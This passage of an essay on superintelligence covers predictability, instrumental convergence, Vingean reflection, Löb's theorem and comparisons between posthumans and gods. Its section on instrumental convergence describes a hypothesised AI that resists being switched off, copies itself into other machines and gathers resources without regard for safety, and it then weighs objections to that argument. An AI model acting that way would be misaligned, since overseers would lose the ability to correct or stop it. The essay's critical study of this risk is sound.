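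Chess makes prediction look easier than it would be with a Power, because everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win, and the rules are fixed and known. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. Outside a game, there may be rules that nobody has discovered. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares people in that position to someone in the eleventh century who might not recognise an air conditioner as a way of cooling a room, even when given the blueprint.

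The forecast also depends on a record of past results. As a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* noted, people expect Kasparov to beat ordinary masters because he has beaten so many of them. Elo ratings only summarize such results, so Kasparov's rating wouldn't predict how a stranger playing under his name would do. In the novel, the Known Net had similar records for Class Two perversions, and its forecast failed because the Blight wasn't one.

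### Forecasting without the goal

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong post from about 2012, argued that explaining a future AI's advantage by calling it "intelligent" doesn't help people predict anything new. This criticism is largely fair when the AI's goal is unknown. If you didn't know whether Kasparov was trying to win or lose, his skill would make an extreme result more likely, but you couldn't predict which extreme.

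Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, offered something to put in place of the known goal in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot that wants only to play good chess. Unless its designers took special care, he argued, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The reasoning runs as follows:

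1. An agent has some final goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. Certain means help with nearly any goal. An agent usually achieves more if it goes on existing, thinks better, and has better technology and more matter and energy.
3. Keeping the goal itself belongs on the list. Bostrom's park-bench maker would judge a proposed change of heart by its present goal, and a future in which it no longer cares about benches is a future with fewer benches.
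4. A sufficiently intelligent agent will notice all this, so it will tend to pursue these means unless they cost more than they bring in.

A forecaster could expect a Power to want energy without knowing how it would use it. Arbital illustrates this with a giant alien machine. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently and that somebody intelligent had designed them, without knowing the machine's purpose.

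The main objection is that actual machines may not pursue a means even if it is useful for most possible goals. Suppose an agent faces two doors. Behind one is a single outcome, being switched off, and behind the other are three outcomes to choose from. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, it will choose the second door for three goals in four. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But the three-in-four figure assumes that goals are drawn at random, which is not how engineers build machines. If they all built machines that preferred being switched off, every machine would take the first door. Turner later objected to people citing the theorems as evidence about trained AI systems.

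The first step is also open to doubt, because a trained system may have no stable final goal, several that conflict, or one so modest that a bigger share of the planet wouldn't help achieve it. Instrumental convergence is therefore a much weaker basis for prediction than the Elo formula, which thousands of players test every weekend. It does give a reason to expect some behaviours from any mind that pursues a large, open-ended goal, which is more than anyone could infer from the word "intelligent". But it doesn't reveal the final goal, so Ravna couldn't have used it to tell whether Old One helped her out of revenge or concern.

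### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that designs its own replacement faces the same difficulty as humans, since the replacement is supposed to be smarter. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the AI has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new system will see, think or do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" in a 2015 paper of that name. They wanted to know how an agent could have justified confidence in a successor whose actions it could not predict.

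They studied a simplified agent that acts only on proof. Call its system of axioms and rules T. The successor also uses T, and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. This looks like an ideal candidate for trust, and the parent tries to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe:

1. If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
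3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. It can't establish the second in general, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that for any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can prove P. This holds for any system strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If T could prove "if T proves P, then P" for every P, it could do so for "0 = 1", and it would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove the second line for all actions at once, only for actions that it can prove safe directly. The parent would have to go through the successor's possible actions one at a time, which is what it was trying to avoid by building something smarter.

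To prove the theorem, logicians construct a sentence S that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves S, then P". Suppose T proves S. Then T also proves "if T proves S, then P". Since proofs in T can be checked within T, T proves that it proves S, and so it proves P. This whole argument can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P". If T also proves "if T proves P, then P", then it proves "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S. T therefore proves S and, by the first argument, P.

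One way around the obstacle is for the parent to build a successor that uses slightly weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each successor then needs a weaker one still, so an agent that starts with a hundred levels of strength runs out after a hundred generations, even though each generation is supposed to improve on the last. Relaxing the rules carelessly can cause a different problem. Fallenstein and Soares discuss an agent that has to press a button at some point and is satisfied once it has proved that its successor will make sure it gets pressed. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

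People can trust cleverer people without proving anything about them. A patient, for example, relies on a surgeon's training and record, and accepts some risk. Fallenstein and Soares knew that a realistic agent would also have to reason with probabilities, but they used proofs to make the difficulty precise. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and showed that a reasoner using it comes to trust its own future probabilities in a certain sense. This removes part of the obstacle, but the first successor of its kind would still have no track record to judge it by.

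### Yampolskiy's impossibility result

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued that a superintelligence is unpredictable in principle. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its every decision.

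This theorem formalizes Yudkowsky's remark about Kasparov, but it needs more conditions. A reader of Arbital asked whether someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. In principle someone could, which was Sullivan's point about universal computers. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who worked through one position a second without sleeping would need more than 1,100 years to predict a single move. So the theorem should be that nobody can predict the decisions in time to use the predictions. The theorem also fails for games as simple as noughts and crosses, where a child can learn perfect play and a superintelligence could do no better.

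With those repairs, Yampolskiy's conclusion seems right. It doesn't contradict the claim about outcomes, because he was writing about the specific actions a system takes, even when people know its final goal. Someone playing Kasparov can expect to lose without being able to predict his moves. Yampolskiy also allowed that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance.

Yampolskiy's result matters more outside chess, where steps and outcomes are harder to separate. Nobody minds which moves Kasparov uses to win, but a passenger on the way to the airport minds a great deal if the driver takes a short cut through a crowded market, even if the forecast that they will arrive comes true. If somebody asks a superintelligence to end a disease, people can perhaps predict that the disease will end, but they will have to live through whatever the machine does to end it. The machine's steps are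 therefore outcomes for the people they affect. Yudkowsky was right that one can sometimes forecast which outcome a smarter agent will steer toward, but the forecast may leave out most of what people would want to know.

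## The comparison with religion, 1999 to 2026

When Sandberg wrote about "applied theology" in March 1999, subscribers to the Extropians list had been arguing for about ten days over whether to call posthumans gods. Vinge's phrase suggests the same comparison, which later writers used both to attack speculation about superintelligence and to defend theology. A few also argued, as the novel's theologians do, about Powers that may already exist.

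### Calling posthumans gods

Adrian Spidle, who had founded a Church of the Modern Era, was designing a theology for the future. He expected people to network their improved brains and eventually link up with minds on other planets, until the network controlled all matter, space and time. Spidle called this network God. Since it would control time, he reasoned, it must already be at work, so people could learn about God by studying the universe. By that reasoning, no discovery in physics could show that God didn't exist, because every discovery would count as learning about God.

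Sandberg was reminded of the Omega Point, the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's idea that evolution converges on God. He thought the problem was the capital letter, and said he would rather see humanity become "a whole pantheon". Another subscriber objected that the word "god" carried too much emotional baggage. Spidle replied that he was writing for people outside the movement, so the word would do fine. Spencer (1999), in *THEOLOGY*, asked whether those people had no baggage of their own. He suspected that Spidle feared his argument would lose force without the word, and suggested that losing force might be just what it needed. Without the word, the argument consists of a forecast about brain implants and a claim about controlling time, and Spidle offered no evidence for the claim.

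Delvieron (Glen Finney, not the Hal Finney who made the butterfly argument) asked what would make a being a god. He found two fairly constant criteria, power and worship. Sandberg thought that transhumanists overemphasised power because so many of them were atheists, and that many believers cared more about worship.

Delvieron (1999), in *PHIL:Extropianism and Theology*, then worked out which gods an Extropian could accept. The movement's principle of perpetual progress ruled out any god who would limit a civilisation's growth. Its principle of rational thinking meant that believers had to keep doubting whether their gods existed and investigating whether they did or could be created. Spencer had already asked why a value system centred on a god was better than one without. Delvieron's rules don't answer that question, since a person could follow all of them without mentioning a god.

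In one of Delvieron's sample theologies, an ancient species has its own Singularity, and the resulting God sends out hidden nanoprobes to record every intelligent creature. When a creature dies, God runs the recording and asks whether it wants to be resurrected. In another, the Powers insist they are not gods and sue anyone who founds a religion around them.

The day after posting these, Delvieron sent his list of fifteen divine roles. Sandberg added a sixteenth, explanation, because people had once explained thunder by Thor's battles with giants. He thought punishers and destroyers would be "all too easy" to build, and suspected that the wish to rule was left over from primate hierarchies. Separating the roles is useful because a superintelligence could easily be a destroyer without being a judge or companion.

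### Carrico's table and the replies

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric and wrote the blog Amor Mundi, thought changing the vocabulary wouldn't help. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema*, matched three traditional attributes of God with three things futurists hoped for, and each of those with a more ordinary activity:

| Theology | Futurism | Ordinary counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Science and other well-supported belief |
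| Omnipotence | Greatly extended powers, especially very long life | Healthcare that people consent to |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Public investment and private enterprise for the general welfare |

Carrico noted that theologians have never managed to fit the three attributes together. A God who can do anything seems unable to know everything in advance, and it is hard to explain why a good God who knows about the world's horrors and could prevent them does not. He thought futurists had scaled these impossible ideas down until they sounded like engineering projects, which drew their passion from theology and whatever sense they made from ordinary activities. Carrico was an atheist but fairly relaxed about religion. He objected on political grounds that people who identified with imaginary posthumans were neglecting the living people they shared a world with.

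A commenter answered that some present choices depend on forecasts. For example, if today's five-year-olds have a substantial chance of living a thousand years and today's fifty-year-olds don't, we have a reason to put more effort into saving the children. Carrico said he had nothing against foresight, as long as it grew out of present struggles and allowed for many scenarios. In the same exchanges, someone answered the comparison with religion by pointing out that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons. You can't learn from their motives which one works, so somebody has to examine the substance. Another commenter doubted that anyone inside the movement could do this impartially, because the movement behaved like a cult.

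The point about antibiotics is correct, so a forecast can't be refuted by pointing out that it sounds religious. Carrico's logical objection doesn't apply to superintelligence, because the contradictions come from the prefix "omni", and a mind can know far more than people do without knowing everything. The third row of the table is the weakest because it matches abundance, which is a quantity of goods, with benevolence, which is a character trait. Yudkowsky's later view of superintelligence is also hard to explain as a disguised belief in a loving God.

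Carrico's critique succeeds against Yudkowsky's position in 1996, when he was sure that Powers would be ethical. It also gives outsiders a reason to discount enthusiasm. If people would want to believe something whether or not it was true, widespread belief in it is weak evidence, and outsiders have to rely more on the arguments for it.

### Theology as an early science

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, welcomed the comparison. In *Theology May Become a Science of Superintelligence*, Cannon (2017) noted that astronomy grew out of astrology and chemistry out of alchemy. He wrote that people arguing about superintelligence imagined they were the first to consider it, but their ancestors had been writing long books about it for millennia and "just didn't call it 'superintelligence'". He hoped that researchers could get to a science of superintelligence sooner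 by reading those books.

Astrology and alchemy are less encouraging precedents than they look. Astrologers watched the same planets that astronomers watch, and alchemists heated real metals, so both left observations that their successors could use. Theologians could have done the same only if there was a superintelligence for them to observe, as Cannon trusts there was. A reader who doesn't share that trust can still borrow from theology, but mainly its arguments, such as those about whether a being can be both all-powerful and all-knowing.

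Scholars of religion have mostly asked instead what transhumanists themselves are doing. Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity*, traced their hopes to theosis, the Christian idea that humans can become God or godlike. He followed it from St Paul through Luther to Hegel, who held that God becomes fully actual only as humanity reaches complete self-consciousness. Zimmerman found much the same idea in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that intelligence will spread through the universe and wake it up, except that Kurzweil expects our posthuman descendants to do this.

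Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, use William James's psychology to argue for treating transhumanism as a religion. James thought mystical experiences were hard to put into words, seemed to reveal hidden knowledge, passed quickly, and happened to people rather than being something they did. He judged these experiences by their effects on a person's life, whatever their cause. Horváth and Lovász suggest that by this standard an experience induced by virtual reality could be as valid as one induced by prayer, and they wonder whether a video conference might be an early transhumanist ritual. They also concede that a hallucination could change somebody's life. Their test may therefore show that transhumanism works as a religion for some of its followers, but the result doesn't depend on whether any superintelligence ever exists.

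### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom, whom Cannon describes as "not remotely religious", has argued that there probably are superior minds already. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, uses "cosmic host" for whatever being or beings have preferences that dominate at the largest scale, including any other universes. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A host probably exists, because there are several ways to get one. Somebody may be simulating our world. The universe may be infinite and so contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, or there may be many universes. There may be a god. Humans may also build a superintelligence that later becomes part of a host.
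2. The host may not directly control every region, because some are out of reach or because it chooses to hold back. Bostrom imagines parents who hope their child will take over the farm but won't inject a serum that would guarantee it.
3. It may care what happens in those regions anyway, and it can influence them indirectly. Suppose it controls places that we care about, and treats them according to how it predicts we will act. Once we realise this, we have a reason to do what it wants, although it has never contacted us.
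4. Its members may share norms, either because advanced minds grow alike or because each adjusts to what it expects the others to do.
5. We would then have reason to respect those norms, from prudence and also from ordinary decency. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open even if he is strong enough to get his way.
6. So we should design any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, and the host may well want us to build one.

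Bostrom means this seriously but tentatively. The manuscript is a draft in bullet points, and much of its argument is qualified with "may". A reader who gave each of the six steps a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument a chance of about 12 per cent.

The first step is also less secure than it seems, because it relies on part of step four. An infinite universe contains many civilisations, but if most can never reach one another, they don't jointly dominate anything unless they can coordinate by predicting one another. A simulator or a god would avoid this difficulty.

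Even if there is a host, its wishes are hard to guess. Bostrom considers civilisations that lose control of their AIs. If nearly all of those AIs end up with the same goal, a host made up mostly of them might prefer that we lose control of ours too. If they end up with competing goals that each need vast resources, the host might prefer that we keep control. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, so we can't tell which outcome the host would prefer. Bostrom grants that without a message from the host, we may have to rely on our own thinking about morality, and suggests imagining how observers from other cultures or evolutionary backgrounds would judge us. That exercise is sensible, but it doesn't depend on whether a host exists.

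*God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (Cannon, 2024) restated Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host", much as Hara Ra had done with Yudkowsky's Powers in 1996. Cannon was delighted with the result, and compared step two with the Mormon teaching that God gave up power over this world so that people could learn to become like God. The substitution is partly fair, because Bostrom lists a deity among the candidates. But he also allows for a host whose members fight or ignore one another, and "God" is a misleading name for such a group.

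### Alexander's superentity

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged at Slate Star Codex, had described a more traditional God, using a stranger argument. *The Hour I First Believed* (Alexander, 2018) begins with two players in separate rooms who must each decide whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. Each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain, so each can check that the other will accept a deal and keep it. They can then cooperate without communicating, which is called acausal trade.

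He then imagined two superintelligences, one that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. They agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They can avoid the war by rebuilding themselves as a single mind that wants both, in a 60–40 mix.

The third ingredient is a puzzle about a coin. God, whose predictions are always right, tells you he has flipped a coin. If it had come up tails, he would have given you $1,000,000, but only if he predicted you would pay him $5 on heads. It came up heads, and he asks for the $5. Paying gains you nothing now. But before the flip you would have wanted to be someone who pays, because such a person gains an average of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $5 = $499,997.50.

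Alexander combined these with the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically consistent universe exists. In each universe, he supposed, a superintelligence eventually takes over. It can't reach other universes, but it can calculate what the simplest ones contain and trade with the superintelligences there. Merging their values is more efficient than bargaining over each trade, so they all adopt one combined set. Strong superintelligences may give weak ones extra weight for the same reason that it is better to be someone who hands over the $5, since any of them might have been weak. Together they form a single mind that spans all universes and maximises the total good of its members, which utilitarians would call the moral law.

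This superentity has no direct power in our universe, but it knows what we do. It may care about us because some of its members had kind makers, or because we may one day build another member. It could reward us by simulating copies of a dying person and continuing that person's life in the simulation. Alexander had arrived at an all-knowing being, identical to the moral law, that watches how people behave and may reward them after death. Delvieron's alien saviour had used nanoprobes to offer a similar afterlife in 1999.

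Alexander published the essay on 1 April, during Passover, and noted that an atheist speculating about God on April Fools' Day can claim to be "only kidding". Issawiki's page of notes on the essay, *The Hour I First Believed*, calls the date plausible deniability and takes the argument at face value. Alexander probably took the component ideas seriously and enjoyed seeing where they led, without quite believing the conclusion.

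The argument has gaps at several steps. Issawiki points out that several AIs might share a universe without any of them taking it over, and that an AI built to consider only what its actions cause might never trade acausally. Most civilisations might also fail to give their AIs the values they intended, in which case the combined values would look alien to us. The step to the moral law has a problem too, because utilitarians count every creature that can suffer, including those with nothing to offer in a bargain. A reader of Alexander's essay objected to its account of the afterlife, arguing that if copying people moved part of their consciousness, building a perfect replica of someone on the Moon would instantly leave the original half as conscious.

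### What could count as evidence

An observation should change your confidence in a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more or less likely than the alternatives do. We should expect to see no sign of a host if one exists but never interferes, and also if there is no host, so seeing no sign doesn't help us decide between the two. Alexander's superentity can't act in our universe at all, and no observation made here could directly confirm it or rule it out.

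Some of the premises are easier to test. Astronomers can measure the curvature of space, which bears on whether the universe is infinite. Researchers can give AI systems access to one another's code and see whether they cooperate. Evidence of an infinite universe and of such cooperation would make a host more plausible, but it wouldn't show what the host wants.

The theologians of *A Fire Upon the Deep* have much better evidence. In chapter 7, Grondr tells Ravna that Relay has known Old One for eleven years and knows who it was before it transcended. He classes it as a variant of the "Type 73 pattern", which is rarely malicious. Messages from Powers are of limited help. Few Powers keep communicating for more than five or ten years, and people have a million explanations for this, thousands of them supposedly from the Powers themselves. Ravna picks the simplest, that superhuman minds change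 too quickly to last. She and Grondr can also watch what Powers do, and when observers misclassified the Blight, its attack on Relay exposed the mistake. Someone who misjudges the cosmic host might never find out, because on Bostrom's account it could have good reasons to stay silent.
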